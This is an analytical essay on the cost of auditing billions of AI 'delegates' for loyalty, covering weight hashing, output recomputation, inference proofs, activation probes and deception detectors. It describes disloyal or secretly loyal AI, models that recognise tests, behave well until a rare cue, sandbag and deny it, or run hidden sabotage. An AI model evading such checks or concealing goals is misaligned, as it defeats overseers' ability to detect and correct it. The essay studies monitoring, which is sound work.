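# What it would cost to verify the internals of billions of AI delegates, and how far sampling audits could cut the bill

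## What would a regime have to check in its AI delegates?

Every ruler governs through subordinates who have their own aims. A minister waiting for a chance to betray the ruler gives the same speeches as a loyal one. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose interests may differ. The usual result in a company is waste, but in a dictatorship it can be a coup, because the soldiers and guards the ruler depends on are also the people best able to remove him or her.

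Power does not solve this problem. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) points out that neither force nor money can give dictators "the minds of their subjects". The Roman emperor Nero was proudest of his lyre playing, and the Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize. He concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. But the cities had every reason to flatter him and would have sent the prizes however he played, so the prizes were not evidence that he played well.

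Suppose a regime rules through AI systems. A delegate is any running AI system that acts for the regime, and the centre is the authority, human or AI, in whose name the delegates act. Because a delegate is software, the centre can copy it, pause it mid-task, read the numbers inside it and restore it to an earlier state, none of which an emperor could do to a general. But reading and testing delegates takes computation, and a regime with billions of them would have to do it on the same stock of chips that runs the delegates. How much computation would the checks need compared with the work itself?

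### Why copying is not enough

Copies of one AI may well agree with each other, but a regime would still have to check that they agree with the centre. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which gives itself a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive, and concludes that no principal-agent problem would remain among the staff. A footnote qualifies this considerably, saying that the problem would get worse between the AI executives, who know everything, and the outside shareholders, who know almost nothing.

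Copying an AI delegate also copies any flaw in it. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group might use AI to seize power, notes that an entire AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems. A regime may therefore face a whole class of identical disloyal delegates, rather than the single disloyal officer it might face in a human army.

Present-day systems also give little reason to assume loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models as agents representing one person among others who push back. A Claude Sonnet model given added instructions to stay loyal still had a harm rate of 19.4 percent on the paper's benchmark. The remedies tested mostly traded one fault for another, because models that leaked less also refused more requests they should have granted. These were lapses under pressure from a counterparty, so the figure doesn't estimate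 how often a delegate would plot against its centre. It does show that instructing a model to be loyal doesn't guarantee that it will be. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that the burden of checking falls on the principal, because an AI's output can look competent and trustworthy without being accurate.

### The proposal: reset, supervise, test and read

The idea of verifying loyalty in software is older than today's AI models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it to emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. A regime could establish the loyalties of one saved emulation through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software, then copy it billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. It would replace each working copy with a fresh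 one after a short time, before experience could change the copy's values.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. More broadly, it argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. In this argument, verifying loyalty prevents such an institution from being corrupted from within.

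A delegate's goals could drift even though computers can store a goal without error. To be useful, a delegate has to learn facts and adjust its habits of thought, and in humans at least, values seem to be mixed up with those habits. If AI systems resemble humans in this, a lesson learned correctly could still shift a goal. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift might be exceptionally rare, but they do not think anyone can be confident of that, so they describe how an institution could function with delegates that sometimes drift.

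The simplest measure, where a job needs little memory, is to keep resetting the delegate to a state that the centre has already tested thoroughly. This gives the delegate less time to stray and makes testing easier, since testers need to consider only short histories. But a regime that constantly reset all its delegates could not act competently, because some jobs take long experience.

For those jobs the essay proposes supervision by copies that have seen less. If a research task takes months, the centre would work out the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it the necessary skill, test the result, and set it to work. Other copies, which spend far less time on the subject, would have to approve each new insight or design. They might not follow every step, but they could still block anything catastrophic. Where drift is random, the centre can also give the same task to several similar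 delegates, so that one that drifts does not decide the outcome. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later restatement from the research organisation that also hosts the 2023 essay, proposes reloading the original AI to examine successors that have since learned and changed. It compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

The third measure is loyalty tests, in which testers place a copy of the delegate in a simulated situation and watch what it does. They would choose routine situations less often than high-stakes ones, such as a crisis in which the delegate holds a pivotal position, or an encounter with a colleague whose suspicious behaviour it ought to report. If the testers are at least as able as the delegate, they should notice any clue that would reveal the simulation, and can remove it.

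However, testers cannot fake some situations. A history of several years costs too much to simulate. Other inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the two prime factors of a certain very large number. A disloyal delegate could behave perfectly until it saw those factors, which no test would contain. The essay proposes supervising a delegate whenever such an unprecedented input turns up, and inspecting its internals.

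Inspecting a delegate's internals requires transparency tools, which turn a model's internal computations into something an inspector can understand. These tools could show why a delegate behaved well in a test. If it was trying to work out whether the situation was real, it deserves suspicion however it then behaved. The tools might also let testers alter a delegate's beliefs so that it was sure nobody was testing it. Inspectors could also use them to search directly for disloyal goals, dividing the mind among many AI analysts if it is too much for one. Finnveden and colleagues are uncertain how good such tools will become, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could reach a high degree of transparency if it chose its AI systems partly for being readable and was willing to pay large costs.

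The proposal is weakest on cost. The essay estimates that surveillance would take a small fraction of productive capacity, but that estimate is for watching a population, not testing delegates. It concedes that the more extreme tests "could be quite expensive" and answers that testing can escalate gradually. A delegate would first face cheap tests, and the expensive ones would follow only if the results, together with what the centre already knew, made danger likely enough. This is sensible, and doctors order scans the same way, but it relies heavily on the cheap tests. If a disloyal delegate can recognise a cheap test and pass it, the centre has no reason to escalate and never runs the expensive test that might have caught the delegate.

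The essay also raises an ethical problem but sets it aside. Frequent resets and some of the tests would be severe wrongs if done to human minds, and AI systems may turn out to matter morally too. That would not stop an unscrupulous regime, which is one reason to ask what the practice would cost.

### Three things an inspector can check

"Is this delegate loyal?" runs together questions that have very different prices. To separate them one needs to know what a delegate consists of.

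An AI model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to input. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes them as the fundamental parameters that define a model's behaviour. A distinct set of weights is a version. Any number of delegates can run from one version, and they are identical when they start. They diverge as each accumulates a working state: the text it has before it, the memory files it has written, and any changes to its weights since it started. While a delegate processes text, its weights and that text together produce activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out, and says they encode the model's thoughts.

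An inspector can first check whether a delegate is the approved software by comparing its weights with the approved version. If every number matches, nobody has swapped or edited the weights. But a match shows only that the delegate is what the centre approved, and the centre may have approved a disloyal one. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, distinguishes integrity from secret loyalty. Integrity means that no one has made unauthorised or secret edits to the weights, the training data or the training infrastructure. A secretly loyal AI advances somebody's interests while concealing this from others with a legitimate say, including its developer. The two are connected, since tampering with training data is one way to implant a secret loyalty. But if the approved weights already contain the loyalty, every exact copy will too, and comparing files will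 not detect it.

A regime could also read what a delegate is thinking now from its activations. The cheap tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to score activations for one property, such as deception. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two language models. One model describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, so a description that left out too much would give a poor reconstruction. Both tools show only what the delegate is thinking when it is inspected, so they could miss one that would betray the centre in a succession crisis but has no disloyal thoughts while scheduling trains.

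A delegate's goals are the hardest thing to establish, because they depend on what it would do in situations that have not arisen. Banerjee classifies secret loyalties partly by activation breadth, the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour ("activation" here is unrelated to the activations described above). The narrower that range, the less an inspector learns from the delegate's ordinary conduct. Finding a narrow loyalty requires a deep audit, which is a long examination of one version or one delegate that tries to establish its goals through behavioural tests, study of its internals, or both.

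A suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* would make this more manageable. Inspectors could check whether a delegate has decently accurate beliefs about what the centre would say and is motivated to act on them, rather than compare its values with the regime's whole creed. The centre can confirm whether the beliefs are accurate, and the motive is a narrower target than agreement with a very complex set of values. A delegate with that motive would also ask the centre when it was unsure. The drawback is that everything then depends on the centre, a single point of failure. The essay would guard against this by having several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts on the result.

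### Four inspection regimes and an example to price them

The centre also has to decide which delegates to inspect. Under full inspection, it examines every delegate, or all of every delegate's work. Under random sampling, each delegate has the same known probability of being examined. A risk-targeted audit examines delegates that look suspicious or hold dangerous powers; gradual escalation is one such scheme. Under hierarchical verification, some inspectors check the delegates, and higher-level inspectors check those inspectors. A real regime would presumably combine these methods.

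The natural measure for comparing their costs is the inspection share, which is the computation spent on inspection divided by the computation the delegates spend on their work. At a share of 1 percent, inspection is a minor overhead, while at 100 percent it uses as much computation as the delegates' work. Costs can then be counted in delegate-years, where one delegate-year is the computation one delegate uses in a year of work. Neither measure depends on the price of chips. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, running the delegates and inspecting them both become cheaper, and the share stays the same.

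The numbers below describe an imaginary regime. They are an illustration, not a forecast, and their merit is that they are round.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Delegates | 10 billion, all of equal size |
| Computation for their work | 10 billion delegate-years each year |
| Versions | 1,000, with 10 million delegates each on average |
| One deep audit, of a version or of a single delegate | 1,000 delegate-years |
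| Detection rate | below 100 percent |

Treating all delegates as equal in size is a simplification, since a real regime would surely run many small ones for clerical work and a few large ones for strategy. The amount of computation assumed for a deep audit is more open to dispute, because it depends on how hard it is to interpret the internals of a delegate that capable. The assumed amount is what 1,000 delegates use in a year, which is a lot for auditing one suspect delegate but only one ten-millionth of what the regime uses for its work.

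The detection rate is the probability that an inspection of a disloyal delegate finds the disloyalty. There is good reason to assume it is below 100 percent. Some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the international expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At a detection rate of 90 percent, one disloyal delegate in ten would pass inspection. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an inspection of a loyal delegate reports disloyalty. Even if that rate were one in a million, inspecting all ten billion delegates once would produce about 10,000 false accusations, each of which somebody would have to investigate.

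## Do ten billion delegates need ten billion inspections?

Ten billion delegates don't need ten billion inspections, as long as they stay copies. If ten million delegates run from the same weights, anything a deep audit establishes about those weights holds for all of them when they start. The centre therefore needs only one such audit per version, however many copies run from it. In the example, auditing 1,000 versions at 1,000 delegate-years each takes one million delegate-years, or 0.01 percent of the delegate-years the regime uses for work in a year.

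Other costs do grow with the workforce. The centre has to confirm that each running copy still has the weights it audited, and it has to read the working states that delegates build up on the job. The cost of reading depends on how much work the delegates do rather than how many there are, because a delegate that works twice as long produces twice as much to read.

| Unit of cost | What the centre pays for | What makes the bill grow |
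|---|---|---|
| Version | A deep audit of the weights | More distinct sets of weights |
| Copy | Evidence that the weights are unaltered | More running copies, or more frequent checks |
| Work | Reading the working state | More text for the delegates to process |

### Is this copy the version the centre approved?

The cheapest check uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other weights with the same one. The centre computes the digest of the approved version once and compares every copy's digest with it. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, already signs each model version it publishes, using a standard from OpenSSF, an open-source security group. One signature covers a list of digests for all the model's files, including its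 configuration.

Insiders can tamper with a model's weights after delivery, so checking them only on delivery isn't enough. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at the technology company ByteDance, and argues for checking a model before each use.

A single digest shows that the weights have changed but not where. To locate the change, the centre needs a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The inspector cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one digest remains at the top. If the top digest doesn't match the approved one, the inspector compares the two beneath it with their approved versions and follows the mismatch down to the altered block. For two million blocks, this takes about 21 steps.

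Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At the same rate per parameter, hashing a model with a trillion parameters would take about four and a half hours. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes on the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model and is up to 269 times as fast, which would cut the time to about a minute.

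The theoretical minimum is even lower. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up two terabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts GPU memory speed at one terabyte per second or more, so reading all the weights once could take as little as two seconds.

The one-minute estimate is based on a best-case speed-up for much smaller models, so it could easily be off by a factor of several. This hardly matters, because a delegate that stopped for a minute every day would lose 0.07 percent of its working time.

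Faster hashing would not stop someone who controls the machine from presenting the approved weights for hashing and then loading different ones. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, want to close this gap with hardware attestation. A protected part of the chip measures what the machine loads and signs the measurement with a key that ordinary software cannot reach. The centre then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved digest. In their 2025 design, extending attestation to the GPU still depended on a future generation of Intel hardware. Attestation also shifts trust to the chipmaker, so a regime that bought its chips abroad would rely on a foreign supplier to vouch for its own officials.

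Finally, the centre can check the delegate's output. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and uses random numbers to choose among them. If the centre knows the seed that generated those numbers, an inspector can rerun the same text on a trusted copy of the model and see whether the same tokens appear.

Rerunning a model usually doesn't reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always took its top-scoring token. The paper's method therefore compares outputs token by token and measures how far each choice departs from the one a trusted copy of the model would have made. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the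 method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one whose weights had been compressed to four bits each, a common way to save money.

Recomputing a text is also three to five times as fast as writing it, because a model can process a finished text all at once. If inspectors recomputed 1 percent of all output, the inspection share would be between 0.2 and 0.33 percent.

Compression changes nearly everything a model writes, so almost any sample of output will expose it. But a saboteur could edit the weights so that the delegate behaves differently only in response to one rare cue, and its ordinary output would still pass recomputation. Hashing the weights would catch that edit however narrow its effect, which is a reason to use both checks.

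### What a cryptographic proof adds

An inspector who recomputes an output needs the weights and a trusted machine to run them on. With a cryptographic proof, the inspector needs neither. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how an operator commits to one model in advance and then proves for each response that this model produced it.

Such proofs have only recently become practical for large models and are still expensive. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, depending on the length and number of texts. On two other models the range was 17 to 68 times, although the low figure is partly due to Solberg's software running that model slowly. At public prices the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents, and one processor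 core could check it in 19 seconds.

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 at the heaviest load tested. The operator commits to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks one token at the end of a 1,024-token text, while a *Sable* proof covers the whole reply.

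At an overhead of 50, proving everything the delegates do would take 50 times as much computation as the work itself. Proving one reply in 10,000 would reduce this to 0.5 percent of the computation used for the work.

Engineers can also sample within a reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's computation into chunks. The prover must seal the intermediate results at every boundary, but then proves only some of the chunks. In a test with 47 chunks, proving the first, the last and five random chunks in between took 22 percent of the time needed to prove them all. But somebody who cheated in just one of the 45 chunks in between would have an eight-in-nine chance of escaping detection on any one reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also proves only selected parts. Its method committed to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while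 a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds.

Solberg's proofs also require converting the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, that version's top choice of token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 percent of positions. A regime that adopted this method would have to audit the whole-number version, because that version would be the one governing. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving responses from unmodified serving software, but the published timings are for much smaller models than FlashProve's.

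I would expect a regime to use proofs sparingly.

The centre already has the weights, and on its own machines recomputation provides much the same assurance as proofs at a small fraction of the cost. Proofs would be worth their cost where delegates run on hardware the centre does not control, such as an ally's data centre.

A valid proof shows only that certain weights produced a certain output from a certain input. Like a file comparison, it cannot detect a secret loyalty in the approved weights. The proof also covers whatever the delegate has stored in its memory, since that is part of the input, but it does not test what the stored text might lead the delegate to do.

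### When copies stop being copies

The savings so far depend on one audit covering millions of delegates. But useful delegates learn from their work, and what they learn makes them different from one another.

At present most of this learning happens in text. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave their weights frozen and rely on memory that they read back as context. Such memory can still change behaviour considerably. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes personal agents that update a stored picture of the user with each interaction and use it to guide their next action. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents can learn from the feedback they receive in ordinary work, with no change to their weights.

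Agents can also apply lessons from one task to another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies systems in which agents write down skills in plain language and retrieve them later. If the memory is shared between tasks, a rule that an agent learned while repairing one kind of program may appear in its instructions for repairing another. If many delegates used the same memory, a bad lesson could affect all of them even though every hash of their weights still matched.

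But text memory loses a lot of information, which gives developers a reason to put lessons into the weights. When an assistant's context fills up, it typically summarises the context and continues from the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* found that three rounds of this kept only 36.8 percent of the knowledge, while training the same knowledge into the weights kept 80.4 percent. *WASP* (2026) gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared frozen model, and keeps updating it as the user asks more questions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in context with learning in weights, and its results favour further work on combining them.

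The hash check cannot vouch for an adapter trained after the centre approved the model. The frozen part of the model still matches its approved digest, but the adapter has no approved digest because its weights did not exist at the time. Honest learning and sabotage both produce new weights, and the check cannot tell them apart. Spoczynski and Melara note that every such change requires a new measurement and a new signature. A signed record of each update would let the centre trace where an adapter came from, but it would not reveal whether the delegate's goals had changed along with its skills.

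The regime needs a separate deep audit for each effective version. The number of effective versions starts at 1,000 and rises by one for every delegate that has changed too much for its version's audit to cover it. If the centre audits each effective version once a year, the cost rises as follows.

| Delegates that need their own audit | Effective versions | Inspection share for deep audits |
|---|---|---|
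| None | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 101,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 million | about 100% |
| All | about 10 billion | about 100,000% |

Even if only one delegate in a thousand needed its own audit, the audits would use as much computation as all the regime's work.

The table doesn't specify how much a delegate can learn before it needs a new audit. A clerk that has memorised its colleagues' names is presumably still covered by its old audit, but an envoy that has spent three years negotiating with a rival power probably needs a new one, even if its weights have never changed. Most delegates will fall between these cases, and the regime's costs depend heavily on where it sets the threshold.

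Resetting delegates keeps the number of inspections down but discards what they have learned. To keep the useful lessons, the centre could collect them from all its delegates, train a new version on them, audit that version and send it out to replace the old one. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly proposes exposing a few copies to any important piece of information and testing whether their goals have changed before the rest absorb it.

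If the centre replaced all 1,000 versions every week, it would need 52,000 deep audits a year, for an inspection share of 0.52 percent. That is affordable, and weekly replacement suits lessons that are useful to everybody. It does little for the envoy, whose knowledge of one counterpart is useless to ten million other delegates. Jobs like the envoy's would still produce one-of-a-kind delegates.

### The price of uniformity

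Identical delegates are cheap to audit, but any fault the audit misses is present in every copy. Karvonen and colleagues give a harmless example, in which a bug in Anthropic's serving software kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Hashing the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it wasn't in them, but comparing outputs with a trusted copy could have.

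A shared disloyalty would be much worse than a shared bug. Suppose that 1 percent of versions are disloyal and that a deep audit finds 90 percent of those. Of the regime's 1,000 versions, one disloyal version would slip through on average, and ten million delegates would run on it. If every delegate were unique and the same odds applied to each, the expected number of undetected disloyal delegates would still be ten million, but they would be scattered across the regime with no common plan.

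The ten million copies could act together without communicating. The same public event could trigger them all at once, and each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Majority votes among delegates would not help either. They can cancel out random drift, but copies with the same fault will tend to vote the same way.

If the whole regime runs on a single version, the same assumptions give a 99.9 percent chance that no delegate is disloyal and a 0.1 percent chance that all ten billion are. With 1,000 versions, the chance that at least one disloyal version gets through rises to about 63 percent, but that version would usually control only a thousandth of the workforce. This assumes the versions fail independently. If the regime derived them all from one original model, they could inherit the same fault, and a thousand versions would then offer little protection.

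A regime could add some variety by doubling the number of versions to 2,000. This would raise the inspection share by only 0.01 percentage points, though training separate models from scratch would cost far more than auditing them. The centre could then assign sensitive posts so that the delegates guarding a weapons site never came from the same original model as the delegates watching them.

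## What does it cost to read a delegate's internal state while it works?

Auditing a version doesn't show the centre what a delegate is thinking on its thousandth day of work. To find that out, the centre has to read the delegate's activations while it works. A probe, the cheapest tool for this, adds well under 1 percent to the cost of the work.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

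score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Engineers run the model on thousands of texts labelled, say, harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to average the activations over the whole text and score the average, but in a long text the harmless tokens then drown out a single dangerous sentence. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, scored each token separately instead and kept a moving average of the scores:

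average(t) = α × score(t) + (1 − α) × average(t − 1)

The moving average starts at zero. They set α to 0.5, so each new token's score counts for half of the updated average, and they used the highest value the average reached as the score for the whole text. Suppose four consecutive tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0. The moving average climbs to 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and then 0.94, so the text scores 0.94, whereas a plain average would be 0.0004.

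All this takes little computation because the delegate has already computed the activations, and the probe adds relatively few multiplications. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. By the same rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the monitored model itself uses 54 billion, so the probe adds about 0.0007 percent.

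### What the alternatives cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors to spot requests for help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 AI-written prompts for training, half of them harmful, and tested the monitors on new ones. Besides probes, they tried separate, smaller models that read the same text from scratch. They also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer, which reuses the main model's computation up to that point. The last column below applies their percentages to the regime's ten billion delegates.

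| Monitor | Added computation, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection of harmful requests | Delegate-years per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1%* | Worse than the smallest separate model | 10 million |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% models | 10 million |
| Probe read after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models | 300 million |
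| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About equal to the 25% model | 425 million |
| Separate smaller models | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Better with size | 60 million to 2.5 billion |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call the figures with asterisks illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model's design. The arithmetic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that 0.1 percent is a high estimate for a probe. The retrained layer looks like the most efficient option, because it performs as well as a separate model that uses about six times as much compute. But nobody had yet tried to fool these particular monitors, and the ranking might change if somebody did.

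Other teams report similar savings. The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model classifier of comparable accuracy. The ratio depends on the size of the language model used for comparison. They note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the total cost. For the regime, that would mean another ten billion delegate-years, or one equally capable monitor for every delegate.

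These ratios count only arithmetic, and a running service has other overheads. The Chinese technology company Ant Group found in its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) that its probe added less than 0.5 percent to the cost of serving a model. The probe scores every token for harmful requests, unsafe answers and made-up facts at once.

Monitoring slows a delegate more if the centre wants to keep the activations for inspectors to examine later, because the data then have to leave the graphics chip. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this that slowed a model by 0.4 to 6.8 percent on batches of stored work and by about 6 percent in live use. Existing tools added between two and 15 times as much delay. At 6 percent, copying alone would take up 600 million delegate-years.

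Storage would be a worse problem. At two bytes per activation, the 46-layer model above produces about 0.4 megabytes per token. A delegate writing 50 tokens a second would fill about 600 terabytes a year, so the centre could keep only a small sample.

### What a probe misses

A probe detects only the property that its training examples illustrate. McKenzie and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide in advance what to look for and label data for it, so the probe will miss any risk nobody thought of. Most of the properties probed for so far concern the user, such as whether they want a biological weapon or help with a cyberattack. McKenzie and colleagues' own probe detects conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. A delegate that intends to betray its centre may not be having any of these conversations.

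Probes make many mistakes even at the task they were built for. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. On unfamiliar data, McKenzie and colleagues' probe averaged more than 0.91, but it caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations when the alarm was set so that just 1 percent of harmless ones triggered it. The best language model they tried caught 55 percent.

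Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a probe that checked each delegate 100 times a day would raise an average of one false alarm per loyal delegate daily, leaving the regime with ten billion to investigate each day. This is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind pass the cases a probe flags to a stronger monitor.

Long prompts cause further trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks, then tested them on such requests hidden in very long prompts filled out with computer code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Two of the probe designs below use attention, which means the probe learns which tokens to give more weight.

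| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe with a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

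The plain average missed nearly everything, for the reason given above. The moving average caught nearly everything, but in a million tokens some harmless passage will often score highly by chance, and a rule that keeps the maximum score will then raise a false alarm. The windowed probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time, mostly avoids both faults. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Accuracy on long inputs matters a great deal for delegates, because the audit of a version provides the least coverage for delegates with the longest working states.

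Unfamiliar material can also mislead a probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its accuracy, so a regime that can label such examples has an easy remedy.

### What would an example of disloyalty look like?

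An expert can label a prompt as a request for a weapon by reading it. Labeling a delegate as disloyal requires knowing what it believes and wants, which the text may not show. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need.

Their argument uses a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to misbehave when it hears a trigger phrase may be closer to the opossum, and a detector that catches it could still miss a model that deceives strategically. A model told to act as a traitor may only be playing a part. Some prompts that seem to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so its answer is honest.

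The regime's own records would hardly help to train a probe, because a centre with several thousand confirmed betrayals to train it on would have to deal with more urgent problems first.

Researchers have therefore worked with substitutes, mostly lies they instructed a model to tell. Even among these, no single probe catches every kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, but scored 0.374 on one set, where guessing would score about 0.5. The best single probe they could pick in advance averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

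They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and match their probes to those. This would take little extra computation, as a hundred probes at 0.0007 percent each would add less than 0.1 percent. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If each probe wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of loyal steps, and the probes' errors were independent, the hundred together would flag almost 10 percent.

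Reading more of the model's layers doesn't reliably help either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* got its best results on harmful requests by reading every layer. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that reading more layers did not always help lie detectors on types of lie absent from their training.

### Have probes for deception held up?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares lies that a model tells on instruction with lies it has learned in training. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One type, for example, deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied it when asked. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

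The researchers graded detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. One probe scored 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on trained ones. Another, of their own design, fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the same two tests. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but that score is inflated because the researchers had chosen the cases by reading the same reasoning.

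Cooney and colleagues also reran an influential 2025 test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the share caught fell to 73.2 percent. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other methods.

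In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, got much better results with far more data. For *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), they collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them doesn't require a theory of what the model wants. The researchers also let some probes combine information from many layers and tokens.

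To catch sabotage with a probe that detects falsehoods, they add a question after each step of an agent's work, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and fill in the answer "No" on its behalf. The probe then reads the activations produced by that answer, which is a lie if the agent has been pursuing a secret task. They subtract the score for a filled-in "Yes" so that the topic alone doesn't set off the alarm.

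On one collection of sabotage tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider when false alarms were set at 1 percent of steps, which is where it matters most. At that rate, the best probe on one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage than a language-model monitor did.

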